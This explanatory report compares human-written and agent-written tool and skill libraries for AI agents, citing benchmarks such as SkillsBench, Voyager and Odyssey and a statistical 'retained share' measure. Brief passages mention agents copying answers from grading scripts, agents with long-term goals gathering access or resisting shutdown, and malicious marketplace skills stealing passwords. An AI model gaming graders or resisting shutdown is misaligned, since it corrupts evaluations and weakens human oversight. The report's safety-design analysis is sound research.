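# Human-written tool libraries and agent-written skill libraries: what benchmark results show

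## What tools, skills and libraries are, and why it matters who writes them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it judges the task finished. A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as running commands or opening and saving files, and passes the output back to the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists prompts, memory, tools and control logic among the parts of this outer layer, and notes that changes to it are usually quicker to make and easier to undo than changes to the model.

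Many agents also have a library, a store of programs and written procedures that they use across tasks. A library is fixed if people write everything in it and the agent cannot add to it, and self-growing if the agent can write its own entries and keep them for later tasks.

Suppose a sales office receives a spreadsheet from its branches every Monday, and an agent has to clean it. Some orders appear twice, the dates are stored as text with the day before the month, and a few amounts are missing. The agent starts with primitives, the basic actions that its harness supplies. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a harness with fifteen tools, of which a model typically uses two, one for editing files and one for running commands in bash, a text interface for running programs. With those two, the agent could clean the spreadsheet using throwaway commands, then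 work out the steps again the following Monday.

### The same procedure as code and as instructions

The obvious improvement is to save the procedure. One way is to write it as a function:

```python
import pandas as pd

def clean_sales(path_in, path_out):
    """Clean the weekly sales export and save a copy."""
    rows = pd.read_excel(path_in)
    rows = rows.drop_duplicates(subset="order_id")
    rows["date"] = pd.to_datetime(rows["date"], dayfirst=True)
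    rows.to_excel(path_out, index=False)
    return {"rows": len(rows),
            "missing_amounts": int(rows["amount"].isna().sum())}
```

A tool is a function that an agent can call. The harness gives the model each tool's name, a short description and an input schema, which lists the inputs and their types (here, two file paths). To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each input. The harness then runs the function and returns the result to the model, which never has to read the code.

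The function leaves one matter open: it counts the missing amounts, but someone still has to decide what to do about them. Instructions in plain language can cover that. The usual container for them is a file called SKILL.md, in a format that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published as an open standard on 18 December 2025. For the Monday spreadsheet it might look like this:

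```markdown
---
name: weekly-sales-cleanup
description: Removes repeated orders and repairs dates in the weekly
  sales export. Use when a branch sends its sales spreadsheet.
---
1. Run scripts/clean_sales.py. Save to a new file and leave the
   original alone.
2. If amounts are missing, look the orders up in the invoice sheet.
   If there is no invoice, leave the cell blank and list the order
   in your reply. Do not estimate.
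3. Compare the total with the one in the covering email. If they
   differ, stop and report the difference.
```

Agent Skills' *Specification* sets few rules. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file. The file must open with a name of at most 64 characters, identical to the folder's name, and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The instructions that follow them can take any form. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates, so one skill can combine code with prose.

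An agent loads such a skill in stages. When it starts up, the harness gives it only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads text). If a description fits the task, the agent opens the full SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping to 5,000 tokens or fewer. It reads the other files only when it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a skill that fills in PDF forms. The agent opens SKILL.md with a shell command, then reads a second file about forms, and can run a bundled script without reading either the script or the PDF into its context. By the specification's figures, 200 skills would take up about 20,000 tokens at startup, compared with up to a million if the agent had to read every instruction file in full.

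This arrangement depends heavily on the one or two sentences that describe the skill. If the description is vague, the agent may never open the skill, however good the instructions are. The specification's example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs."

### Where a tool ends and a skill begins

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, formally defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no test of the agent's goal and current observations. π is the policy, which takes the observations and the history so far and returns the next action. T is the test for stopping, and R is the interface, which consists of a name, the inputs and the form of the output. In the spreadsheet case, C holds when a branch has sent its export and the user wants it clean. The numbered steps make up π. T is true once the totals agree or the agent has reported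 that they do not.

The policy may also return another skill instead of a basic action, so skills can nest. For example, a monthly report skill could start by calling the weekly cleanup skill four times. This is how large libraries grow from a few basic actions.

By contrast, Jiang and colleagues treat a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *SkillsBench*, a test of how much skills help. They argue that tools and skills can both be reused and can both contain runnable code, but only a skill gives guidance on how to carry out a procedure.

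In practice, a program can be both a tool and a skill. Once clean_sales.py is in the library, the agent can call it like any other tool, but the script is also a skill because it preserves a procedure for a class of tasks. Researchers label such programs differently, so a reader who compares their results has to check what the agent stored and whether it could use it again.

### How an agent adds a skill

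Agents wrote spreadsheet programs of this kind in *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which tested several sets of tools on office work, including 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. In one condition, the agents had a ready-made catalogue with a general spreadsheet tool. In another, they had only a shell and a folder that persisted between tasks, and they wrote their own spreadsheet programs. These included xlsx_search.py, used in 80 pairings of a task with a model, and xlsx_recalc.py, used in 23. The program they used most on these tasks, extract_text.py (254 pairings), had no direct counterpart in the catalogue.

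*SoK* divides a skill's life into seven stages, from discovering a recurring need to revising or retiring the skill. For example, the agent in *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) can create a skill when nothing in its library fits. The agent first specifies what the skill should do and its inputs and outputs. The system then uses this specification to generate the SKILL.md file, plan the rest of the folder and fill it with scripts and, in some cases, tests.

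Next, if the skill has tests, the system runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where errors do no harm, and registers the skill only once they pass. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, patches the skill and tries again. Text-only skills have no such tests, so the system relies on trial execution and on evidence from the attempt that produced the skill, which Lin and colleagues concede is a weaker signal.

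Even the stronger check is limited, because the same system writes both the code and the tests. An agent that wrongly assumed the branch's dates were in American order would probably write a test with dates in that order, and the code would pass.

A registered skill enters a catalogue that the agent receives at the start of each later task. When the agent reuses the skill, it can add notes to a memory file in the skill's folder, for instance that one branch always leaves a blank row at the top. The system can also merge skills that overlap and drop those that keep failing. Other systems use a search instead of a catalogue. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a Minecraft agent, indexes each skill by a numerical summary of its description and fetches the five that best match the new task.

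### How people add one

People follow many of the same steps when they write skills. Anthropic advises authors to run the agent on representative tasks, note where it struggles, and then write skills for those gaps a little at a time. The author then watches the agent use the skill on real work and revises it, paying particular attention to the name and description. For the Monday spreadsheet, somebody in the office would notice that the agent keeps guessing at missing amounts, write the rule against estimates, try it on a few old exports, and put the folder where every agent in the office can load it.

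Skills can get much more scrutiny than that before publication. Contributors to SkillsBench submitted skills together with test tasks, and automated checks rejected any skill that contained a task's expected output or other task-specific details. Including such material is called leakage, because the skill then contains the answer to a test rather than only a general procedure. A maintainer then spent at least half an hour reviewing each submission that passed.

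Open marketplaces can be much less strict. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace, where they stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A skill from an outside source is therefore not automatically safer than one the agent wrote itself. Any safety advantage has to come from an author the user has reason to trust, and from someone reading the file before an agent loads it.

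Humans and agents can also write a skill together. Anthropic suggests that authors ask Claude to write up what worked and what went wrong as material for a skill, so a "human-written" skill may contain sentences that a model drafted. The company also hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills by themselves. For safety, it is probably more useful to distinguish libraries by who controls what enters them than by who wrote them.

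### Why compare the two

One proposed safety design relies on what AI safety researchers call myopic agents, which value only the current task. An agent with longer-term goals has some reason to prepare for the future, for instance by collecting access it does not yet need or by resisting shutdown. A myopic agent has no such reason, but it also has no reason to build tools for later tasks.

Suppose the agent needs 10 minutes to clean the spreadsheet by hand. Writing and testing a reusable script takes 30 minutes, including that week's cleaning, and each later cleaning takes one minute. With the script, the agent is 20 minutes behind after the first week but ahead by the fourth. Over a year of 52 Mondays, the total is 81 minutes instead of 520. An agent that considers only how long each option takes today will clean the file by hand every time.

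A myopic agent would still make tools whose benefit within a single task justifies making them. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, built a coding agent that writes small programs while it works on a software fault. It is told that the programs need not be general, and they are discarded when the task ends. For a fault involving library catalogue records, it wrote a program that printed the records in readable form. An agent therefore need not care about the future to make tools, but a myopic one would forgo the benefit that carries over to later tasks.

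People could supply that part. They do care about next Monday, and they can write the script, keep it in a fixed library and give it to an agent that considers only today's work. This arrangement also lets people check what agents pass on to later tasks. When agents can add to a library themselves, a line that one writes in a skill file in March can still affect what agents do in June, even if no plan lay behind it. Allowing only people to write to the library means that a human reader has to accept any such line first.

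When people write the library instead of the agent, the effect on performance depends on how well they do it. They may write better skills than the agent would, but they may also miss needs the agent encounters every day or work too slowly. We can measure the effect by estimating the retained share, which is the gain from a human-written library divided by the gain from one the agent writes itself.

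People probably don't have to write a fixed library by hand from start to finish, because writing a skill can itself be an agent's current task. A manager could tell a myopic agent to spend the afternoon on a script for the Monday export, and the agent would have good reason to do it well. People would still have to notice which skills are needed, commission them, and check the results before accepting them.

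The same point matters when reading the benchmarks, because in most of them the instruction to write comes from outside the model. In the self-written condition of SkillsBench, the agent must write skills before it starts the task. Lin and colleagues trigger the writing themselves once the agent has made a usable attempt. The Minecraft agent is told in its prompt that its functions will be reused, and the harness stores them. Xia and colleagues ask the agent after every step whether a new tool would help. Mak and colleagues leave the most freedom, with a prompt that encourages reusable tools but does not require them, though the suggestion still comes from the experimenters.

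Scores from such experiments therefore measure how much a library helps an agent that has one. That is the right measure for estimating how the safety design affects performance, because in that design people provide the motive for building a library anyway. The scores are poor evidence about whether models take an interest in their own future tasks. None of these experiments gave a model a series of tasks and an empty folder, without hinting at the folder's purpose, to see whether it would start a library.

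## How to set up the comparison and measure what people could keep

To find out how much of a library's benefit people could supply, an experimenter needs three scores from the same agent on the same tasks: N with no library, H with a library that people wrote, and S with a library that the agent wrote itself. Medical researchers call each condition an arm, so this is a three-arm test.

### Running the test

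The experimenter first holds everything except the library constant: the model version, its reasoning setting, the harness, the tasks, and the time or token limit for each task. The agent in the no-library arm keeps its primitives. On the Monday spreadsheet, it could still run commands and write a throwaway script, but it would have no saved procedure to use. Taking away the command line as well would lower N and make both libraries look better than they are.

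Harnesses need particular care, because human-written and model-written tools often come with different ones. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents in several harnesses on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. With GPT-5 as the model, the agent succeeded on 49.9% of tasks in a harness with human-written tools and on 50.9% in one with model-written tools. Without tools, it succeeded on 36.5% in the first harness and 52.9% in the second. The human-written tools therefore raised the success rate by 13.4 pp and the model-written tools lowered it by 2.0 pp, even though the scores with tools were nearly equal. Anyone who compares libraries across harnesses needs a separate no-tools score (N) for each harness.

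Next, the human and the agent each write a library from practice tasks that do not appear in the test. The agent then attempts the test tasks in each arm, ideally several times. Each attempt starts from a clean copy of the environment, so that nothing the agent saved in one arm reaches another. The experimenter keeps the result for every task, because the error can't be calculated later from the averages alone.

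A self-growing library complicates this because it may keep changing during the test. A faulty skill saved on task 5 can cause many later tasks to fail, and a different task order might have produced a different library. One pass through the tasks measures only one library, which may be better or worse than the agent usually produces. The evaluation should repeat the whole sequence in several orders, starting each run with an empty library. Human authors vary too, so the comparison needs more than one.

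### The retained share

The retained share compares the two gains:

R = (H − N) / (S − N)

Suppose N is 40%, H is 52% and S is 48%. The human-written library added 12 percentage points and the self-written one added 8, so R is 12 / 8 = 1.5.

When S is above N, an R between 0 and 1 is the fraction of the gain that people keep. For example, if H were 46%, R would be 0.75 and a quarter of the gain would be lost. An R above 1 means the human-written library helps more than the agent's own, and an R below 0 means the agent does worse with the human-written library than with no library.

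If S equals N, the formula divides by zero, and if S is below N, the result is meaningless. With N at 40%, H at 30% and S at 35%, R is 2, although both libraries did harm and the human-written one did more. With H at 52% and S at 36%, R is −3, although the human-written library worked well. Li and colleagues ran all three arms in SkillsBench, and S was below N for every agent tested. In such cases the self-written library produced no gain for people to keep, and the experimenter should report H − N and S − N separately.

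Medical statisticians face this problem in trials that compare a new treatment with an established one and a placebo. They often test whether the new treatment keeps a set share of the established one's benefit, which *A studentized permutation test for three-arm trials in the 'gold standard' design* (2016) calls the retention of effect hypothesis. Here the self-written library corresponds to the established treatment and the human-written library to the new one. *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials* (2022) points out that if the established treatment fails in a particular trial, even a useless new one can pass as "no worse".

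*Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* requires three results: the new treatment beats the placebo, it falls short of the established treatment by no more than an agreed margin, and the established treatment beats the placebo by more than that margin. With a margin of 3 pp, a claim that people can replace the agent as author would require H to be above N, H to be no more than 3 pp below S, and S to be more than 3 pp above N.

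### The gap and the normalized gain

R does not measure the size of the effect. Scores of 40%, 41.5% and 41% also give an R of 1.5, but the two libraries are only half a point apart. The experimenter should therefore report the gap, H − S, beside R; in the first example it is 4 pp. The gap also remains meaningful when S is at or below N. If the harnesses differ, the experimenter should subtract the gains instead of the scores. For the two web packages, this gives 13.4 − (−2.0) = 15.4 pp in favour of the human-written tools.

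A third measure, normalized gain, helps with comparisons between benchmarks. Li and colleagues took it from a 1998 survey of physics courses by Richard Hake. With scores written as fractions, it is

(score − N) / (1 − N)

Normalized gain is the gain as a share of the room left for improvement. In the example, the human-written library has a normalized gain of 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20 and the self-written one 0.08 / 0.60 = 0.13. Dividing the first by the second gives R, because 1 − N cancels out, so the measure adds no information within one three-arm test. It is useful when starting scores differ. A rise from 40% to 50% is a sixth of the possible improvement, while a rise from 80% to 90% is half of it. Very close to 100%, the measure exaggerates small gains. With N at 95%, one extra success in 100 tasks is a normalized gain of 0.2.

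Averaging R over several benchmarks is risky because one small denominator can dominate the result. Suppose people gain 10 pp and the agent 1 pp on one benchmark, and people gain 5 pp and the agent 10 pp on another. The two values of R are 10 and 0.5, which average 5.25. Summing the gains before dividing gives 15 / 11, or about 1.4, which is a much fairer summary.

### How little 100 tasks can settle

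Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that if an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its total will typically vary by about 5 tasks from one set of tasks to another. In general, this standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. All three scores in the example have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

That is enough to reverse the result. If S were one standard error higher, at 53%, R would be 0.92 and people would appear to do slightly worse than the agent. If S were one standard error lower, at 43%, R would be 4.

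Comparing the arms task by task reduces the error. A task that is hard for the agent in one arm is usually hard in the others, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of task results. With no correlation, two errors of 5 pp combine to about 7 pp. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually about as large as the error of a single score, which corresponds to r = 0.5 and gives about 5 pp here.

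Even with pairing, the gain from the self-written library is then 8 pp give or take 10 (at the usual 95% confidence), so it could be zero. When the bottom of a fraction could be zero, the confidence limits of the fraction become unbounded, as *Ratios* (2007) shows. According to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), the plausible values can even form two separate ranges or cover every number, and a method that always returns a tidy interval can miss its stated confidence level by any amount. The invented example produces both of these cases when one applies Fieller's theorem, the standard method for ratios:

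| Design | Standard error of a difference | 95% range for H − S | 95% range for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, unpaired | 7 pp | −10 to +18 pp | any value |
| 100 tasks, paired (r = 0.5) | 5 pp | −6 to +14 pp | above 0.4 or below −3.8 |
| 1,000 tasks, paired (r = 0.5) | 1.6 pp | +1 to +7 pp | 1.1 to 2.3 |

The middle row includes large negative values because the true gain from the self-written library might be slightly below zero. The lower limit of 0.4 matters more, because it means that an R of 1.5 from 100 paired tasks is compatible with people keeping less than half of the gain. The same result is also compatible with people doing many times better than the agent.

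A thousand good test tasks are expensive to produce, so running each task several times is often a cheaper way to gain precision. In Miller's worked example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four runs per task halve the variance of a score. More runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance in this example, because the choice of tasks still adds error. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that comparing systems task by task and averaging over repeated runs together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

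A comparison between two arms that share a model can be more precise than the r = 0.5 rule suggests. Mak and colleagues tested two models on 174 tasks in a simulated software company. The individual scores were uncertain by about 6 pp either way, but the paired difference between agents with and without a lasting tool folder was uncertain by only about 2 pp. Pooling the two models explains some of this precision, but most of it comes from ties, which made up 298 of the 348 pairs of results.

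Related tasks make the result less certain. Ten versions of the same spreadsheet problem provide less information than ten different problems, especially if all ten versions depend on one skill. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions made the estimated error about three times larger on one reading test.

### Four differences in one

A self-growing library differs from a fixed human-written one in several ways besides who wrote it. The agent chooses what to write, keeps its work from one task to the next, and often has permission to run any code. Each of these differences could raise or lower S, and each needs an extra experimental arm to separate its effect from the others.

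To isolate the effect of who writes the skills, the experimenter lets the agent finish its library, then gives it to a fresh agent that cannot change it. People then write their own version of every skill on the agent's list, and another fresh agent uses those. Lou and colleagues did something similar, but only models wrote the tools. On the tasks for one website, the small model GPT-5-nano succeeded 9.9% of the time without tools, 12.1% with tools written by GPT-4o and 17.6% with tools written by GPT-5. The same model used both sets of tools, so the results suggest that a stronger model writes more useful ones, although a difference of 5.5 percentage points on 182 tasks is not conclusive.

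Choosing which skills to write is separate from writing them well, since a person may write an excellent procedure for a problem that the agent rarely has. In the extra arm, an agent writes skills from a list drawn up by people, for comparison with the same agent working from its own list. This setup resembles a manager commissioning skills from a myopic agent, so the score is also useful for that safety design.

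To test persistence, another arm gives the agent the same encouragement to write tools, but the harness empties the folder after every task. Any advantage of the self-growing arm over this one comes from what its folder kept from earlier tasks. Mak and colleagues ran a similar test, but their agents with a lasting folder also received a prompt that encouraged reusable tools, so two things changed at once. Writing a library also uses computing power, so the comparison needs a further control that uses the same amount without storing anything.

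Permission to run arbitrary code may matter more than the library. Mak and colleagues tested a setup in which models could write programs, including loops, but the programs could act only through a list of approved functions. The models scored 21.2 percentage points higher on the software-company tasks and 7.7 points higher on the banking, consulting and law tasks when they had an unrestricted shell instead. Neither setup included a stored library. If only the self-writing agent had a shell, researchers could mistakenly credit that whole difference to its skills. Testing both libraries with the shell and both without it would avoid this problem.

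The safety design has to remove only one of the four, the agent's control over what persists. A comparison that changes all four at once will therefore probably give a wrong estimate of how much the design reduces performance.

### What both authors need to have in common

A fair test of two authors also gives them the same working conditions:

- Sight of the task. If the agent writes its skills after reading the test task and a person writes from general experience, the agent has an advantage that has nothing to do with writing. Both should see only the practice tasks, or both should see the same test instructions.
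- Sight of the checker. An author who can read the program that grades the work can write a skill to fit it. Agents sometimes find the program by themselves. During development, Mak and colleagues caught agents with shell access taking answers from grading scripts in a public repository, and they blocked access to it before the runs they reported.
- Number of attempts. An agent that has tried a task five times knows where it goes wrong. Human authors should get the same number of trial runs and the same number of chances to revise, or at least the full records of the agent's attempts.
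- Time spent. Human hours and model tokens have no natural exchange rate. The experimenter can give both authors equal money or equal hours, and should report both figures, because an agent may be able to write many drafts for the price of one human afternoon.

Library size does not belong on this list, because how much an author produces under equal conditions is part of the result. The report of the experiment should still include it. Of the three web packages that Lou and colleagues compared, one averaged 437 human-written tools per website, and the other two averaged 88 and 8 model-written tools.

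A test under equal conditions shows who writes better skills, but the performance lost to the safety design depends on the conditions each author would have at work, which are rarely equal. Office staff may know customers and rules that aren't recorded in any file, while an agent can try the same job fifty times overnight. Estimating that loss therefore requires a second three-arm test in which each author has the time, records and knowledge they would normally have.

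## Minecraft and other games

Games suit experiments on skill libraries because an agent faces the same tasks repeatedly, and the software can count exactly what the agent achieves. In Minecraft, a player starts with nothing, cuts wood and makes a wooden pickaxe. The player uses it to mine stone for a better pickaxe, then progresses in the same way to iron and diamond. A procedure for smelting iron is worth keeping because many later tasks depend on it.

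Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Wang and colleagues built in 2023, ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Its scores are outdated because current models write much better code. Its design is still useful for understanding later systems, as is an unusual experiment in which a different agent received Voyager's finished library.

### How Voyager builds its library

Voyager starts each cycle by choosing a task. Its automatic curriculum sends GPT-4 the general goal of discovering as many different things as possible, along with the agent's inventory, its surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 returns one short task, such as obtaining a wood log. The task should be new but not too hard for the agent's current equipment.

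GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function to carry out the task. The function can call primitives supplied by Wang and colleagues, so GPT-4 does not have to work with individual key presses. They wrote eight of these, including mineBlock, craftItem, smeltItem and killMob, and took others from Mineflayer, an existing package for controlling Minecraft characters. A single call to mineBlock finds the nearest blocks of the right kind, walks the character to them and collects them. Every version of Voyager has these primitives, including the version "without a skill library". Tests of the skill library therefore measure what the agent's own skills add to a small human-written library.

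The harness runs the new function and returns messages from the game and errors from the code. A game message might show that the character needs two more planks to make a stick. An error might show that the code requested an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. A second instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic. It receives the task and the character's state, judges whether the function succeeded, and suggests a correction if it failed. GPT-4 gets four rounds to produce a working function before the curriculum moves on to another task.

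If the critic approves, the function enters the library. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a short description that the harness later uses to find it. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts general advice for it. The harness combines this advice with feedback from the game and searches for the five closest descriptions. In a check of 309 searches, the right skill was among the five 96.5% of the time and came first 80.2% of the time.

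GPT-4 receives the code of those five skills when it writes the next function, which can call them. The stored skill for smelting iron, for example, calls another skill that makes a furnace if the character has none. GPT-4 can build long procedures from short ones this way.

No person checks what goes into the skill library. The critic sometimes makes mistakes; for instance, it did not always recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. The curriculum also proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword.

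### What the library contributed

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier agents that they adapted to Minecraft. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds a review of its own failures, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. Each agent had three runs and could prompt the model for code up to 160 times in each. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three runs. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25, and ReAct and Reflexion collected no more than five in any run.

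Little of this lead can be credited to the library, because the earlier agents also lacked the automatic curriculum, and AutoGPT had no critic. AutoGPT needed 92 iterations on average to make its first wooden tool, Voyager needed 6, and Voyager without its library needed 7.

The library may have mattered more for harder tools. Over three runs per version, Voyager took an average of 21 iterations to reach iron tools with the library and 29 without it, while stone tools took slightly longer with the library (11 iterations against 9). It made a diamond tool in one of the three runs with the library and in none without. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. If the published ranges are standard deviations, the 8-iteration difference for iron tools has a standard error of about 7.5.

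In open-ended exploration, the version without a library tended to stop finding new items in the later stages, which is what one would expect if stored skills help mainly with long procedures. Wang and colleagues do not state how many runs this comparison used. Other parts of the system also had large effects on the number of items found. Choosing tasks at random cut it by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%.

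They also replaced the automatic curriculum with a hand-written one, again without stating the number of runs. The hand-written curriculum had ten steps, from mining three wood logs to mining one diamond, and the agent found fewer items with it. This is a weak comparison because the score counted the variety of items found, so an agent that perfectly followed a list designed to reach a diamond would still have scored badly. The agent also still wrote all the code, so the test concerns who chooses the tasks, which is one of the four differences set out in the previous section.

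A building demonstration with Voyager gives a fairer picture of people choosing and the agent writing. GPT-4 could not see the game at the time, so people either broke the building task into smaller steps or looked at the result and told Voyager what to correct. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, which is a doorway to another part of the game. The demonstration was not scored or compared with anything, but its division of labour resembles the one a myopic agent would need.

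### Giving the finished library to another agent

In the most useful test for the retained share, Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, generated a new world, and set four tasks that Voyager had not attempted. Each version of each agent had three attempts per task and at most 50 iterations per attempt. In one condition, AutoGPT received the library Voyager had built. The table gives the number of successes, with the average number of iterations in brackets.

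| Task | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | Voyager without its library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (39) | 2 of 3 (36) | 3 of 3 (19) |
| Golden sword | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (18) |
| Lava bucket | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (21) |
| Compass | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (26) | 3 of 3 (18) |
| All tasks | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

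For Voyager itself, the library added only one success in 12 attempts but reduced the number of iterations needed by 22% to 47%, depending on the task. The library's apparent value therefore depends heavily on whether an experiment records successes or iterations.

With the library, AutoGPT went from no successes to four. If the library made no difference, the four successes would still occur all with it or all without it about 9% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The skills seem to have helped AutoGPT although it had no part in writing them, so a finished library may be useful to agents other than the one that wrote it.

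The AutoGPT result is encouraging for a design in which people maintain the library, because it is evidence that skills can work for an agent that didn't write them. If skills worked only for their author, perhaps because they depended on habits or memories that the author never wrote down, any outside library would be at a disadvantage. This was a fairly easy case, though. Both agents used GPT-4, so the skills moved to a new harness but not to a new model, and an agent wrote them, not a person. Transfer between agents in office work, discussed later, is a broader test.

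In the table, AutoGPT with all of Voyager's skills did far worse than Voyager with none of them, which suggests that the rest of the harness mattered more than the skill library.

The quality of a self-written library also depends on the model that writes it. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the code and kept GPT-4 to set tasks and check results, the agent found less than a fifth as many items as when GPT-4 also wrote the code. In 2023, a self-growing library therefore required the most expensive model available. The next system was designed to avoid this requirement.

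### Odyssey's ready-made library

*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave a much smaller model a complete library from the start, with 40 primitives and 183 longer skills, such as mineDiamond and craftIronPickaxe. The longer skills check their own requirements. If the character has no iron pickaxe, mineDiamond calls craftIronPickaxe, which in turn calls whatever it needs. Getting a single diamond can involve 13 skills.

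The model writes no code in this system, and the library stays fixed throughout. As planner, the model picks the next subgoal. The harness then searches the library by description, and the model chooses one of the closest matches to run. The model then acts as critic, comparing the character's inventory before and after the run.

It is less certain that people wrote all of Odyssey's skill library. Liu and colleagues took 18 primitives from Voyager and state that they implemented the other 22 themselves. For the 183 longer skills, they write only that they "encapsulate primitive skills into higher-level ones". They credit a language model with writing the skills' descriptions but do not mention one writing the code. The researchers probably wrote the longer skills, perhaps with help that they did not record. Odyssey is therefore probably evidence about human-written skills, but it does not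 prove what people can write unaided.

With these skills, the character finished all 120 attempts at each of five basic tasks within 15 minutes. It had a diamond within five minutes in 21.7% of attempts and within ten minutes in 92.5%. The test didn't include attempts without the library, so it shows that the skills work but not how much they improve performance.

A separate ablation did remove the library. The agent kept only the functions it needed for writing new code, and had to write a program in each round, as Voyager does. Its performance in free exploration fell sharply, and Liu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model could rarely write a program that ran. The graph of these results uses 50% confidence bands, which are about a third as wide as the usual 95% bands, so the lines look more clearly separated than they are.

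The gain from the fixed library, H − N, was clearly large here, but mostly because N was so low. An agent that cannot write a working program also cannot write a useful library, so only people could write one for it, and S − N, the denominator of the retained share, would probably have been close to zero. A stronger model would start from a higher N and might gain much less from the same 183 skills.

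### Why Odyssey's scores cannot be subtracted from Voyager's

The results for Odyssey and Voyager can't be used as a direct test of human-written skills against agent-written ones. Liu and colleagues report that Odyssey found 37 different items in one run of 80 iterations, and they call this comparable to Voyager with GPT-4. Voyager averaged about 63 items in 160 iterations. The difference of 26 items doesn't show which approach works better, because the runs had different lengths and the iterations are different units. In Odyssey, one iteration can run a complete ready-made program, whereas in Voyager it may produce a draft that crashes.

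Liu and colleagues also ran Voyager themselves, which removes some of these problems but not the main one. They used GPT-4o-mini because they estimated that GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment. The 13 tasks were mostly fights for which the character had to prepare its own equipment. Voyager had three attempts per task and succeeded in 24 of 39 (61.5%). Odyssey, which has the ready-made library, had eight attempts per task and succeeded in 72 of 104 (69.2%), a lead of about 8 percentage points.

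However, Odyssey's model had extra training on about 390,000 questions and answers from the Minecraft Wiki. With the ordinary version of that model and the same library, Odyssey succeeded in only 43 of 104 attempts (41%) at the same tasks. Switching to the ordinary model therefore lowered Odyssey's score by 28 percentage points, from 8 points above Voyager's to 20 points below it.

Only a three-arm test with Odyssey's 183 skills as the human-written library would settle the matter, and neither research team ran one.

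### Skill libraries with recent models

More recent Minecraft results come from *EvolvingBrain* (2026), which describes a system that accumulates skills at several levels of detail, from general advice about a domain to single actions. It also keeps a category called Trap Skills, which the experimenters could switch off. They compared it with direct play on a set of Minecraft tasks called VAB-Minecraft, and averaged each score over three runs. These are the success rates without Trap Skills:

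| Model | Direct play | With stored skills | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.7% | 70.9% | 13.2 pp | 0.31 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 75.3% | 5.4 pp | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8% | 74.6% | 5.8 pp | 0.19 |

Turning on Trap Skills raised Qwen's score slightly further, to 73.0%. On DiscoveryWorld, a game-like set of simulated science problems, the three models gained between 4 and 6 percentage points without Trap Skills.

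Stored skills still help recent models, but unlike earlier models, these don't get stuck without them. The weakest of the three gained the most, narrowing its gap with Kimi-K3 from 12 pp to about 4 pp, possibly because stronger models already know, or can quickly work out, much of what the library contains. This comparison didn't test a human-written library, so it provides S − N but not H − N.

Skills supplied from outside can also be unnecessary. *World Editing* (2026) tested agents that modify Minecraft and Terraria by changing their code, which is closer to programming than to playing. Some agents were given skills that summarised the usual patterns for such modifications, as well as one for drawing game images. The agents met 88.5% of the tasks' criteria with the skills (H) and 89.2% without them (N). The images were also slightly more likely to pass inspection without the skills. Toolkits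 for modifying popular games have plenty of public documentation, so the model may already have learned these patterns in training.

### Pokémon and the move to model-written tools

Players of the Pokémon role-playing games spend many hours exploring a large map, solving puzzles and fighting battles. Gemini Plays Pokémon, a public project in which Google's Gemini models played these games, is the best-known example of a harness that started with human-written tools and later let the model write its own.

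*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, describes the early harness. The agent received a screenshot and some information from the game's memory, and could call two specialised tools, one for finding paths and one for solving boulder puzzles. Both tools were separate instances of Gemini with prompts written for those tasks. People divided the work and wrote the prompts, but the model still found routes by reasoning through the moves. With this harness held constant, changing the Gemini model strongly affected progress.

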